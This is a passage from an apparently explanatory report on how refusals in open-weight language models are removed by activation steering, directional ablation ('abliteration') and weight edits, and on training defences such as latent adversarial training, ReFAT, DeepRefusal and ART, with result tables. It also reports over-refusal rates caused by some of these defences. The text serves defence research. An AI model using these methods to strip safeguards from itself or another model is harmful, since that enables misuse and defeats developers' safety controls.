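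Anthropic, the developer of Claude, found an even sharper contrast. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined a Chinese open-weight model that can write working cyber exploits by itself. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time, while the same attacks never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison. It also compared an open model with a complete commercial service, so the result may reflect the filters around Claude more than how firmly Claude itself refuses.

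### Refusals by the model and refusals by the provider

A tester can reach a closed model only through its provider's service, so a harmful request may fail because the model refused or because a filter blocked the request or the answer. *Toward a safer future* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, introduces a Safety Index, published that December. The company separates refusals that come from the provider's interface from refusals that the model writes itself. It tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without a safety classifier, because a motivated attacker would use open-weight models that way.

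The index combines four public evaluations with one that Artificial Analysis built to test whether refusals hold under common adversarial techniques. It covers harms that nearly everyone condemns, such as offensive hacking, child abuse and chemical or biological weapons, and leaves out areas like bias, where the right answer is a matter of judgment. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with more weight on refusals. It includes harmless requests because otherwise a model that refused everything would score highest. Two models with the same score can therefore have different refusal rates, so an operator who mainly cares about refusal should look at that rate separately.

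Because the index tests closed models with their filters and open models without them, a gap between the two may not come from their training. The comparison is fair for someone deciding which model is easier to misuse, but a company that runs an open model behind its own filter can expect better protection than the index suggests. The index does not cover what happens after someone edits an open model's weights.

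An outside filter keeps working when someone steers the chat model, because it runs as a separate program. Suppose a model refuses 90 percent of harmful requests, and a filter blocks 95 percent of the harmful answers the model gives. Out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model answers 100 and the filter lets 5 answers through. If steering removes every refusal, the model answers all 1,000 and the filter lets 50 through, ten times as many. Someone who downloads the weights has no filter, and gets 100 harmful answers from the original model and 1,000 after an edit that removes every refusal. Real filters may block a smaller share than in this example, because wording that fools the model can also fool the filter.

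### Steering eight open models

To test what the models themselves can withstand, Agarwal, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, steered eight open models with two established methods. Both add a vector that represents the concept of a jailbroken answer to the model's internal activations. Universal Steering learns this vector from labelled examples and adds it at every layer. Representation Engineering uses the main direction along which pairs of contrasting prompts differ, and adds it only at the most influential layers.

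Weak steering leaves a model refusing, and very strong steering turns its answers into gibberish. The team therefore used ten harmful requests to look for the strength that produced the most compliance. They then tested that strength on 100 other requests, and Grok-4 sorted the answers into refusal, gibberish, a harmless change of subject, and compliance. The table gives the percentage of answers that complied.

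| Model | Universal Steering | Representation Engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | 57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (compressed to 4 bits) | 91 | 83 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 94 | 76 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 2 | 59 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57 | 82 |
| Phi-4 3.8B | 1 | 67 |
| Phi-4 14B | 55 | 0 |

Only GPT-oss-120B resisted both Universal Steering and Representation Engineering. Each of the other seven models complied with more than half of the requests under at least one of the two methods. Testing with only one method can be misleading. For example, the smaller Phi model looks almost immune and the larger one vulnerable under Universal Steering, but the results are reversed under Representation Engineering.

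The zeros for GPT-oss-120B mean that the search found no usable steering strength. The model mostly refused until the steering was strong enough to turn its answers into gibberish, which prevents misuse as well as a refusal does. But the team tried only two ways of choosing a vector, and added the vector in both cases. Directional ablation doesn't require finding a strength, so the model could still be vulnerable to ablation or to a weight edit.

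Compliant answers were not always useful. Agarwal and colleagues print a reply from Qwen3 0.6B to a request about counterfeiting money. Grok-4 classed the reply as compliance, although its steps hardly went beyond using a fake bill. The figures for the smallest models may therefore overstate the harm, but they are still a fair measure of whether the model stopped refusing.

### Safety built into pretraining

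Developers can build refusal into a model before post-training by changing its pretraining data, which is called safety pretraining. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa et al., 2025) tested whether refusals learned this way are harder to remove. It used six published versions of SmolLM2, all with 1.7 billion parameters but with different safety data.

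One version was trained on unfiltered text, and another only on text that classifiers had rated safe. A third was also trained on unsafe passages rewritten as educational or cautionary ones. Another added labels marking harmful content, another added example dialogues with refusals, and the last combined all these methods. The team ran each version on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, with and without a refusal direction removed from its activations. They call this abliteration, although they removed the direction while the model ran and left the weights unchanged.

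The combined version still refused most harmful prompts after the attack and changed the least. Adding either labels or refusal dialogues to the rewritten text also made refusal more durable. The version with rewritten text alone refused the most harmful prompts before the attack but stopped refusing many of them afterwards, so ranking the versions by ordinary prompting would have put one of the fragile versions first.

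Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that combining several kinds of safety data spreads the safety signal through the model, which makes it harder to erase. Their results are consistent with that, but they did not measure how widely the signal was spread. They also describe training on refusals alone as fragile, although every version trained on refusal dialogues was also trained on rewritten text. With 50 harmful prompts per version, a refusal rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so only large differences between versions are reliable.

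The team ran the same test on several widely used open models. Llama 3.3 lost the most refusals and GLM-4 also lost some, while Qwen3 lost none. The Qwen3 result may have to do with how the team chose the direction to remove. They say they subtracted each group's average from its activations before looking for the main direction of variation. That step removes the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, which Arditi and colleagues used as the refusal direction. Removing the direction the team found evidently weakened refusal in some models, but it isn't guaranteed to do so in all of them. Agarwal and colleagues got harmful answers from two Qwen3 models by steering, so one failed ablation is not good evidence that the family is robust.

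### Older and newer releases under permanent edits

The developer of one refusal-removal tool has reported that edits along a refusal direction work easily on older models but increasingly fail on the latest ones. If so, an operator could gain protection just by choosing a newer release. Young tested the claim on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model. Four pairs had models with 22 to 32 billion parameters, and the fifth had much smaller ones.

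He compared two kinds of edit. The direction-based kind changes selected weight matrices so that their outputs no longer contain one or a few chosen directions. One version removes the plain difference in means. A second version first subtracts the part of that direction that lies along the average harmless activation, and restores the original magnitude of the weights after the edit. A third removes four directions found by grouping the activations on harmful prompts.

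The other kind, Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), adjusts each selected matrix until its output on harmful prompts resembles its output on harmless ones, while preserving its output on harmless prompts. Because ARA does not look for a direction, it can in principle remove refusal in whatever form these matrices encode it.

For every edit, an automated search tried 100 candidates. Among those that hardly changed how the model began its answers to harmless prompts, it kept the one that left the fewest refusals on a separate set of prompts. For the large models, a search typically took 18 minutes on one graphics processor for a direction-based edit and 81 minutes for ARA. The table gives the percentage of the 972 harmful prompts that each model refused, with the older release first.

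| Release pair | No edit | Mean difference | Adjusted direction | Four directions | ARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8, 89.9 | 47.4, 74.3 | 3.9, 14.0 | 42.7, 38.0 | 6.1, 40.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 88.3, 89.3 | 73.8, 90.1 | 45.2, 40.4 | 65.2, 67.8 | 26.6, 0.6 |
| OLMo 2 32B, Olmo 3.1 32B | 83.2, 84.1 | 33.5, 68.3 | 3.6, 65.0 | 27.3, 41.7 | 13.3, 10.8 |
| Mistral Small 2409, 3.2 | 55.7, 73.6 | 32.8, 28.5 | 6.9, 4.0 | 3.7, 7.2 | 4.9, 4.2 |
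| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1, 88.5 | 20.6, 54.6 | 13.8, 18.0 | 12.2, 21.9 | 4.7, 18.9 |

Newer releases were not consistently harder to edit. Averaged over the direction-based edits, the newer model in each pair kept from 1 point less refusal than the older one (Mistral) to 37 points more (OLMo). Under ARA, it kept from 26 points less (Gemma) to 34 points more (large Qwen). The average for the small pair also includes a fourth direction-based method, which Young could run only on those two models.

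An attacker can keep whichever edit works best, so the lowest refusal rate matters more than the average. Under the best edit for each model, seven of the eight large models refused at most 14 percent of the prompts, and the eighth, Gemma 2 27B, refused 26.6 percent. The newest Gemma completely resisted the plain mean-difference edit, but the best edit against it left the lowest refusal rate in the table.

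Before editing, the newer Mistral model refused 18 points more than its predecessor under ordinary prompting, but after editing the two refused at nearly the same rate.

Most of the edits did little damage to the models' general abilities. Average scores on knowledge, mathematics, instruction-following and coding tests changed by −4.2 to +0.9 points. A second classifier rated only 75.1 percent of the large edited models' non-refusals as harmful.

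### Why few of the differences are firm

With 972 prompts, the choice of prompts adds only about 3 points of uncertainty to each rate in the table. The search adds much more uncertainty because it starts from random candidates and may end on a different edit each time. Young ran each search only once on the large models. He repeated all ten searches on the small pair with a different random seed, and the refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. Under ARA, the newer small model kept 14.2 points more refusal than the older one in the first run, but no more in the second.

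From these repeats, Young estimated that the result of a single search has a standard deviation of 9.2 points. A comparison between two models involves two searches, which gives

9.2 × √2 ≈ 13 points.

A difference must be about twice that, or 26 points, to stand out clearly from chance. Only five of the 16 differences between large models are that big. Two are in the Qwen pair, two are in the OLMo pair, and the fifth is the drop for Gemma under ARA.

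The calculation assumes that chance has the same effect at every refusal rate. It may well have less effect near 0 or 100 percent, where rates have less room to vary, and more in the middle. If so, only one of the five still stands out, the rise from 3.6 to 65.0 percent in the OLMo pair. The repeats fit both assumptions about equally well. Both versions of the calculation also assume that searches vary as much on large models as on the small pair, which Young could not check. Results can differ on large models too: a public ARA edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 26.4 percent of the prompts, while Young's own edit, made with the same default settings, refused 40.4 percent.

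The conclusion can also depend on the prompts. In the Gemma pair, the newer model kept 49 points more refusal than the older one on the malicious-code requests, averaged over the direction-based edits, but 7 points less on the public benchmarks. Young compiled the code requests himself, and they make up about a fifth of the test set.

The newer model seems harder to edit along a direction only in the OLMo pair. Averaging over three edits reduces the influence of chance, and the 37-point increase stands out under both assumptions. An edit can fail partly because of the model's architecture. Gemma and OLMo rescale a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which lets some of the removed direction back in. When Young corrected the adjusted-direction edit for this, the newer OLMo refused 7.5 points less, but it still refused 57 points more than its predecessor. Another possible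 explanation, from Labunets, is that varied wording in the refusals a model learns from makes a single direction less effective, but Young did not test this on these models.

Even this difference depends on the method of attack. ARA left Olmo 3.1 refusing only 10.8 percent of the prompts, and a publicly available edited version of the same model refused 0.7 percent. A buyer who chose Olmo 3.1 over OLMo 2 for its resistance would be protected only against attackers who used direction-based edits and nothing else.

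Young cites *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026), which applied one direction-based method to 24 open models and found that model size did not predict susceptibility either. The best predictors were the type of safety training and the architecture. A publisher would therefore need to test the actual release with several kinds of edit, run each search more than once, and judge the model by the lowest refusal rate that results.

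### Edited models in circulation

Many attackers will never run such a search, because they can download a model whose refusals have already been removed. In July 2026 the sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic" (the name of a removal tool), according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). This figure counts some original models more than once, because people upload several edited versions of them. It also leaves out copies that are untagged or hosted elsewhere.

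The number of popular models that have a public version with refusal removed matters more than the total number of such versions. Other people had already published one for nine of the ten original models in Young's study, all except OLMo 2 32B. Young ran eight of these public versions, made from five of the originals, on his 972 prompts, and they refused 6.4 percent on average. Four of them refused less than the best edit his own search had found for the same model. For example, the public edit of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4 percent, while his best edit refused 14.0 percent. Average capability scores for these four versions changed by no more than a point. The refusal rates in Young's table are therefore closer to an upper limit on what an attacker would face.

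Edited versions of GLM-5.3 were also uploaded to Hugging Face. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's researchers had found that the model complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once they removed its safety restrictions. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a version that its uploader had advertised for offensive hacking. Another edited version by the same uploader stayed up, but users have to accept conditions to access it. The uploader claims that this version refuses 7.5 percent of harmful requests.

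Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but a model with its refusals removed was not necessarily designed for either purpose. The developer of the removal tool says it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could strip the safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and giving everyone the resulting models. Taking down the worst examples may slow casual misuse, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

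## Training refusal to survive disturbed activations

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can try to train refusals that hold after someone edits the model. Ordinary refusal training helps little because the model is trained on harmful requests only with its activations intact, so it can rely on one strong internal signal to refuse. Several newer methods weaken that signal during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. In the best cases, they reduce the success rate of the attack used in training from over 90 percent to almost zero. They are less reliable against an attacker who studies the trained model and looks for a new activation direction to target.

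### What happens in one training step

These methods repeat a two-part training step. The inner part finds a disturbance δ that makes a harmful answer more likely. The outer part changes the weights θ so that the model refuses despite the disturbance. It also trains the model on harmless requests so that it keeps answering them. The loss on a text is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives it, so likely texts have a low loss.

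Inner part: choose δ to lower loss(harmful answer | harmful request, θ, δ)

Outer part: change θ to lower loss(refusal | harmful request, θ, δ) + loss(helpful answer | harmless request, θ)

Here is one step with invented numbers. An activation has two numbers, and the model adds them and subtracts 3 to get a refusal score. A score of 0 means a 50 percent chance of refusing, 2 means 88 percent, and −3 means 5 percent. A harmful request gives the activation (5, 0), so its score is 2. A harmless one gives (1, 0), so its score is −2, which means a 12 percent chance. The two activations differ only in the first number, so the refusal direction is (1, 0).

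The inner part ablates this direction. The harmful request becomes (0, 0), the chance of refusal drops to 5 percent, and the loss on the refusal is 3.0. Ablation always sets the first number to zero, so the outer part can lower this loss only by training the model to write some of the harm signal into the second number as well. Suppose the harmful request now gives (5, 1). After ablation it becomes (0, 1), the chance of refusal is 12 percent, and the loss falls to 2.1.

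The same weight change may also move a harmless question that sounds alarming from (1, 0) to (1, 1), raising the chance that the model refuses it from 12 to 27 percent. Training on harmless requests is meant to reverse this. After many training steps, the harmful request might give (5, 4) while harmless ones stay at (1, 0). Ablating the original direction then leaves the harmful request at (0, 4), and the model still refuses it 73 percent of the time.

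### Searching for the worst disturbance

Latent adversarial training searches for a new disturbance for every training example. In earlier versions, the disturbance pushed the model away from the right answer but not toward any particular wrong one. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use disturbances that push the model toward a specific harmful answer. The older version did about as well as theirs against some attacks but much worse against others.

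The researchers used gradient descent to find vectors that make the harmful answer likely, and added them to the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They limited the length of each vector so that the search wouldn't just wreck the activations. They then trained the model, with these vectors added, to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. The researchers disturbed only the prompt's tokens, because the search and the training use different answers to the same prompt. To protect ordinary behaviour, they mixed harmless conversations into the training of Llama-2-7B. For Llama-3-8B, they instead penalised the model for departing from the original model's predictions on such conversations, which generally worked better.

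The published models were also trained with disturbed input embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens before the first layer, so the results below reflect both kinds of training. The figures are attack success rates for Llama-3-8B, in percent.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training only | With latent adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAIR (another model rewrites the request) | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
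| Prefilling | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| GCG (text optimised with the model's gradients) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Many examples of compliance, plus GCG | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

The training did not include any of these attacks, so its protection carried over to unfamiliar prompts. The automatic judge sometimes counted failed attacks as successes, so the true rates may be even lower. The model still answered 99.8 percent of harmless requests written to resemble the harmful ones in style, but its MMLU score fell from 63.8 to 61.3. Training took about nine times as much computation as plain refusal training, while R2D2, an older method that searches for adversarial text during training, took more than 6,500 times as much.

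Sheshadri and colleagues found the method hard to tune because its results depended on the data, the layers and the size of the disturbance. They tested it only on models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. They could still get past the trained Llama-3 with a manually written prompt that presented a question about a weapon as an interest in history.

Protection against prompts did not extend to ablation. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in the Llama-3-8B model that Sheshadri and colleagues had released. The attack succeeded on 45.0 percent of harmful requests, against 53.3 percent for the original Llama. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025), Xie, Zhang and colleagues report that ablation succeeded on 91.0 percent of requests after latent adversarial training and 92.5 percent before.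 The two teams used different requests and judges, which may explain why their success rates differ so much, but both found little benefit. One likely reason is that the training disturbs only the activations of prompt tokens, at four layers and by a limited amount, while ablation acts at every layer and on the answer's tokens too.

The training may also make refusal easier to locate. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, studied the older version of the method in Llama-2-7B. They found that refusal became more concentrated, although they had expected the disturbances to disperse it. In the trained model, two components accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in the differences between harmful and harmless activations, compared with 54 percent in the original model.

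They then ablated each model's own refusal direction and sent each one 520 harmful requests. The latent-trained model refused 16.9 percent and the original 20.4 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. A third version, trained with disturbed embeddings only, refused 38.1 percent. The latent-trained model refused more often when the ablated direction came from the original Llama instead of from itself, so a tester who reused the original's direction would have overestimated how well the model's refusals survive.

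### Computing the disturbance instead of searching for it

Refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, replaces the search for a worst-case disturbance with directional ablation. Yu and colleagues justify this with two findings about what such a disturbance looks like.

The first concerns jailbreak prompts. The team compared the activations of harmful requests before and after four kinds of successful jailbreak, including GCG and PAIR. In all three models, the average shift pointed largely against the refusal direction. When the team reset the signal along that direction to its level before the jailbreak, the attacks mostly stopped working. Ablation therefore reproduces much of what these prompts do inside the model, without anyone having to find the prompts. All four attacks use a single message, so this does not show that jailbreaks that build up gradually over a conversation work the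 same way.

For the second finding, the team added the refusal direction and 99 random vectors to the activations, one at a time, and ranked them by how far each shifted the model from refusing towards complying. Refusal directions taken from the last few layers ranked close to the most damaging. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a random vector in a space with thousands of dimensions is unlikely to affect refusal much. A direction can rank above all 99 and still be far less damaging than the worst one a real search would find.

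The computation is cheap because it needs only averages. Latent adversarial training runs the model forwards and backwards about 11 times per training step. ReFAT needs about 1.5 forward runs and one backward run. Every four steps, it takes 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts and computes a new direction for each layer. It then minimises

½ loss(refusal | harmful request, ablated) + ½ loss(refusal | harmful request) + loss(helpful answer | harmless request)

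The ablation covers roughly the last three quarters of the layers and applies only to harmful requests. Ablating in half the cases gave the best balance between refusing with the signal and without it. The table compares the original and trained models, in percent. The first four rows are attack success rates on 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench.

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
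|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation | 53.3 → 10.4 | 85.6 → 21.1 | 92.8 → 18.8 |
| GCG | 27.1 → 13.3 | 63.5 → 16.6 | 61.4 → 11.6 |
| PAIR | 29.9 → 11.5 | 69.7 → 21.8 | 38.4 → 8.8 |
| Direct request | 10.4 → 7.6 | 41.1 → 5.8 | 28.7 → 5.2 |
| Harmless XSTest prompts answered | 97.2 → 97.6 | 92.4 → 88.4 | 89.2 → 88.7 |
| MMLU score | 65.9 → 65.2 | 58.9 → 58.2 | 52.0 → 52.4 |

After ReFAT, ablation raised Llama's rate of harmful answers by less than 3 points over its rate on direct requests. Llama trained to refuse on the same data without the disturbance gave harmful answers 50.8 percent of the time under ablation, so the added protection came from the disturbance. ReFAT also protected against prompt attacks, though not always better than latent adversarial training, which searches for its disturbances. On Llama, GCG succeeded 13.3 percent of the time after ReFAT and 9.1 percent after latent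 adversarial training, but PAIR succeeded less often after ReFAT.

The training only slightly reduced performance on harmless requests and general ability. The result for harmless requests may be somewhat inflated, because the training data included 150 other XSTest prompts. Under ablation, the trained Llama sometimes opened with a willing or playful phrase and then declined, so a judge that looked only at the first few words would misread those answers.

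The shortcut also narrows the protection, because a difference in means captures only what separates the particular harmful and harmless prompts used to compute it, whereas a search can exploit any weakness the model has at that moment. Yu and colleagues found GCG prompts that still worked on the trained Llama, and these often led it to answer in slang or in another language, such as Italian. The team had computed the directions from prompts in ordinary English and suggests using more varied ones.

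### Ablating at random

Xie and colleagues designed DeepRefusal to protect against both ablation and prefilling. Before training, they compute a single refusal direction with the method of Arditi and colleagues and keep it fixed. During training they remove it at random places:

h′ = h − QM (r · h) r

Q is 1 if a random draw selects the layer and 0 otherwise, and M works the same way for the token. Each has a 50 percent chance of being 1, so ablation affects a quarter of all layer-token positions on average. Because the signal disappears at random positions, the model has to be able to rebuild it at many depths. Unlike ReFAT, DeepRefusal applies the ablation to harmless examples too.

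Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model has to break off and refuse. Training took about 45 minutes on one GPU, with 2,000 harmful examples, 4,000 harmless ones and 500 meant to limit over-refusal. The attack success rates before and after training are in percent.

| Attack | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation of the model's own direction | 92.5 → 0.2 | 90.4 → 36.9 | not reported | 78.9 → 0.0 |
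| Prefilling | 86.8 → 0.4 | 30.1 → 0.0 | 95.8 → 0.2 | 17.5 → 0.0 |
| Request disguised as code | 87.1 → 0.2 | 49.0 → 0.0 | 86.5 → 73.5 | 89.6 → 0.0 |
| GCG | 24.0 → 2.0 | 34.0 → 6.0 | 82.0 → 8.0 | 46.0 → 0.0 |

Xie and colleagues summarise their results as a reduction of about 95 percent. That figure fits most of the table, but an attacker would choose the methods that still work. Ablation still worked on more than a third of requests in Llama-2, and disguising requests as code still worked on nearly three quarters in Mistral. The protection carried over to other languages. In tests with Chinese, French, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam, no trained model gave harmful answers to more than 6 percent of requests.

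The team also trained Llama-3-8B with each half of the method alone, which shows how well training on one kind of disturbance protects against another. These are the attack success rates in percent.

| Training | Ablation | Prefilling | Disguised as code | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful openings only | 77.7 | 3.0 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| Random ablation only | 0.0 | 83.7 | 5.2 | 50.0 |
| Both | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

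Training against ablation gave almost no protection against prefilling, and training with harmful openings gave little protection against ablation. A publisher who trains a model against only one of these attacks should expect the other to keep working. Combining the two kinds of training protected against GCG far better than either did alone, although the GCG tests used only 100 requests.

Ablating more often during training makes refusal harder to remove, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless prompts. When the team raised the probability of ablation from 0.3 to 0.5, the success rate of ablation attacks fell from 73.5 to 3.3 percent, and over-refusal rose from 23.5 to 28.5 percent. At a probability of 1, over-refusal reached 49.5 percent. Across the four models, the standard setting produced over-refusal of 8.5 to 30.5 percent on 200 harmless prompts that sound alarming. The team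 gives no over-refusal figures for the original models, so it is unclear how much of this came from the training.

General knowledge hardly changed, and Llama-3's score on school mathematics fell from 75.4 to 72.4. MT-Bench scores for conversation quality fell in every model, and Llama-3's fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10. Plain refusal training on the same data also lowered these scores, and lowered them more in two of the four models, so the data probably explains much of the loss.

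### Rehearsing the weight edit

Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) simulates the permanent weight edit during training instead of ablating activations as the model runs. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) developed it in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* after finding that existing open-weight defences, which were meant to prevent fine-tuning on harmful examples, did not stop abliteration. The best of the five defences, TAR, simulates such fine-tuning during training. It reduced the success rate of fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 76.6 to 50.4 percent, but abliteration still worked on 83.0 percent of requests.

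In ART's inner part, the training program computes a refusal direction at every layer, edits one layer at a time, and measures how much more likely the harmful answers become. It keeps the most damaging edit, which it looks for again every ten steps. The outer part then minimises

−log loss(harmful answer | edited model) + 2 × loss(safe answer | unedited model)

The first term gets smaller as the harmful answer becomes less likely in the edited model. It does not train that model to write a refusal. The program computes this term's gradient in the edited model but applies the update to the unedited weights, which the developer will publish.

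For Gemma 3 1B, ART reduced the success rate of abliteration on BeaverTails requests from 93 to 49 percent. It also reduced the success rate of prefilling from 20 to 5 percent, although it does not train against prefilling, and that of the two attacks together from 96 to 67 percent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of abliteration fell from 99 to 65 percent, but fine-tuning attacks worked as well as before, at 76.8 percent. Adding ART to a model that already had TAR gave success rates of 43.0 percent for fine-tuning and 67.0 percent for abliteration. ART therefore protects against the kind of attack it trains against and helps with prefilling, but it has to be combined with another method to protect against fine-tuning.

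These rates look much worse than those for ReFAT or DeepRefusal, but they come from a harder test. Kuo and colleagues tried editing each layer at three strengths and counted a request as answered if any edit worked, which for Llama-3.1-8B means up to 96 attempts per request. The ReFAT and DeepRefusal papers report the success of a single ablation.

The effect on harmless requests is a bigger concern. Gemma refused none of the ordinary instructions in the Alpaca collection before ART and 11 percent afterwards. Unlike XSTest prompts, these instructions do not sound alarming, so users would notice the refusals. Answer quality, measured by overlap with reference answers, fell only slightly. The team gives no scores for knowledge or mathematics after ART. It presents the method as a first attempt and says no defence it tested closes the gap. It believes robust safety for open-weight models will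 require removing the harmful knowledge itself, because an attacker who gets past refusal can otherwise bring it out.

### When the attacker estimates a new direction

In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) propose a competing defence and compare several of these methods on common models. They object that ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART leave harmful and harmless activations separable, so an attacker can compute a new direction from other prompts, another layer or another token position.

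In the invented model from the start of the section, harmful requests gave (5, 4) after training and harmless ones gave (1, 0). The difference is now (4, 4), which weights both numbers equally. Removing that direction from (5, 4) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which returns the refusal score to −3 and the chance of refusal to 5 percent. A method that recomputes the direction during training would remove this one next, and the model would have to encode the signal along yet another direction. But training eventually stops, and the attacker can then estimate the direction again.

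Xie and colleagues anticipated the objection and tested the trained Llama-3-8B with five directions. They took one each from the original model, the trained model and a classifier, and constructed two with the methods that Wollschläger and colleagues used to find several refusal directions in one model. None of the five attacks succeeded on more than 1.3 percent of requests, although the same methods had succeeded on 47 to 93 percent in the original Llama. Real models can evidently learn sturdier refusals than the toy model does. However, the five-direction test covers only one model, and in Llama-2 the trained model's own direction still worked on 36.9 percent of requests.

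ReFAT addresses this by recomputing the directions every four training steps. Xie and colleagues also tried recomputing them, in a variant of DeepRefusal, but found the new directions unstable. Under ablation, their Llama-3 variant gave harmful answers to 75.8 percent of requests, compared with 10.4 percent in Yu and colleagues' own tests of ReFAT. This is not a fair test of ReFAT, because the variant changed one part of DeepRefusal and did not reproduce ReFAT itself. The variant also gave harmful answers to 76.2 percent of requests under prefilling, which suggests that its training had gone wrong more generally. Still, ReFAT's published figure may not hold in a new implementation.

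Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) use a stronger test in *Decoy Direction Optimization*. They ablate a direction, estimate another while that ablation is active, and continue until they are removing several at once. They tested four trained defences on Llama-3-8B, including ReFAT and latent adversarial training. Even the best of the four had a worst-case attack success rate of 58 percent. A single ablation succeeds 85 percent of the time on the undefended model, so training helped, but much less than the original papers suggest. Muhamed and colleagues have an interest in promoting their own defence, but it did slightly worse on this test, at 65 percent. They did not test DeepRefusal or ART.

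Re-estimating the refusal direction from the defended model does not always produce a stronger attack. Xie and colleagues also tested Llama-3-8B with circuit breakers, the defence that disrupts a model's processing of harmful content. Ablating the defended model's own direction worked on 1.2 percent of requests, while ablating the direction from the original Llama worked on 48.0 percent. Publishers often release the original model too, so testers have to try both directions. They may also need to search different layers, because Young cites a 7-billion-parameter model in which adversarial safety training moved refusal to an earlier layer without spreading it over more dimensions. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes another defence for open weights, warns that durability tests mislead unless testers re-derive their attacks from the defended model.

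Young notes that defences built around an estimated direction may also be less effective against edits that do not use one, such as ARA. The original tests of ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART did not include ARA, so a publisher who uses one of these methods would have to test the trained model against ARA before release.

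## Defences that move, spread or disguise the refusal signal

To abliterate a model, an attacker has to find a direction that carries refusal and remove it without ruining the model. Methods such as ReFAT and latent adversarial training teach a model to refuse even when the refusal signal is disturbed, while the defences below change the signal itself. Some spread refusal so widely that removing it damages the answers, or tie it to the model's recognition of harm. Others make the direction hard to find by blurring the difference between harmful and harmless requests or by adding a stronger false signal. *Fool's Gold* does not rely on refusal and instead makes the hazardous answers wrong.

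### Longer refusals

Typical refusals are short and similar, and Labunets traces the shared refusal direction partly to their common opening words. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, tried to spread the signal by changing what a model writes when it refuses. They collected 4,289 harmful prompts and had GPT-4o write a three-part answer to each, with a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical reason. For example, the answer to a question about how to spoof email addresses explains what spoofing is, declines to give techniques and describes the damage phishing does. They fine-tuned three small chat models on these extended refusals, mixed with 5,711 ordinary instruction-and-answer pairs.

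They then abliterated both the original models and the trained ones. For each model, they tried every candidate direction and kept the one that removed the most refusals while leaving at least 70 percent of answers coherent. The figures show the percentage of 550 harmful questions each model refused and its percentage score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, before and after abliteration.

| Model | Refusals, ordinary training | Refusals, extended refusals | MMLU, extended refusals | Coherent answers after attack, extended refusals |
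|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100 → 20.7 | 100 → 92.7 | 46.4 → 41.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 → 15.1 | 100 → 90.9 | 65.0 → 64.5 | 98.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 → 13.6 | 100 → 96.7 | 59.6 → 54.4 | 96.2 |

The ordinary models' refusal rates fell by about 80 points, and their answers stayed fully coherent. The extended-refusal models' rates fell by only 3 to 9 points, but some of their answers became incoherent, and two of the three models lost about 5 points on MMLU. This damage partly helps the defender, because an attacker wants a model that is still useful. It also makes the refusal rates less certain. The judge sorted answers into safe and unsafe, so it may have counted a garbled answer, or one that gave only the neutral overview, as a refusal. If it counted every incoherent answer from the extended-refusal Llama as a refusal, that model's true refusal rate would be nearer 82 percent,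 still four times the ordinary model's.

The team believes the longer answers spread refusal over more dimensions. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless activation. In the smallest Qwen model, abliteration reduced this distance by 38 percent after ordinary training and by 13 percent after extended-refusal training. In Llama the reductions were 26 and 18 percent. That difference seems too small to explain refusal rates of 21 and 93 percent, so the distance is at best part of the explanation.

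Extended refusals are easy to produce and need no special training method. But Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only the removal of a single direction, on models of at most 7 billion parameters, and did not measure over-refusal. Before relying on the result, a publisher would have to test edits that remove several directions and edits that don't use directions at all.

### Moving harmful requests out of the way

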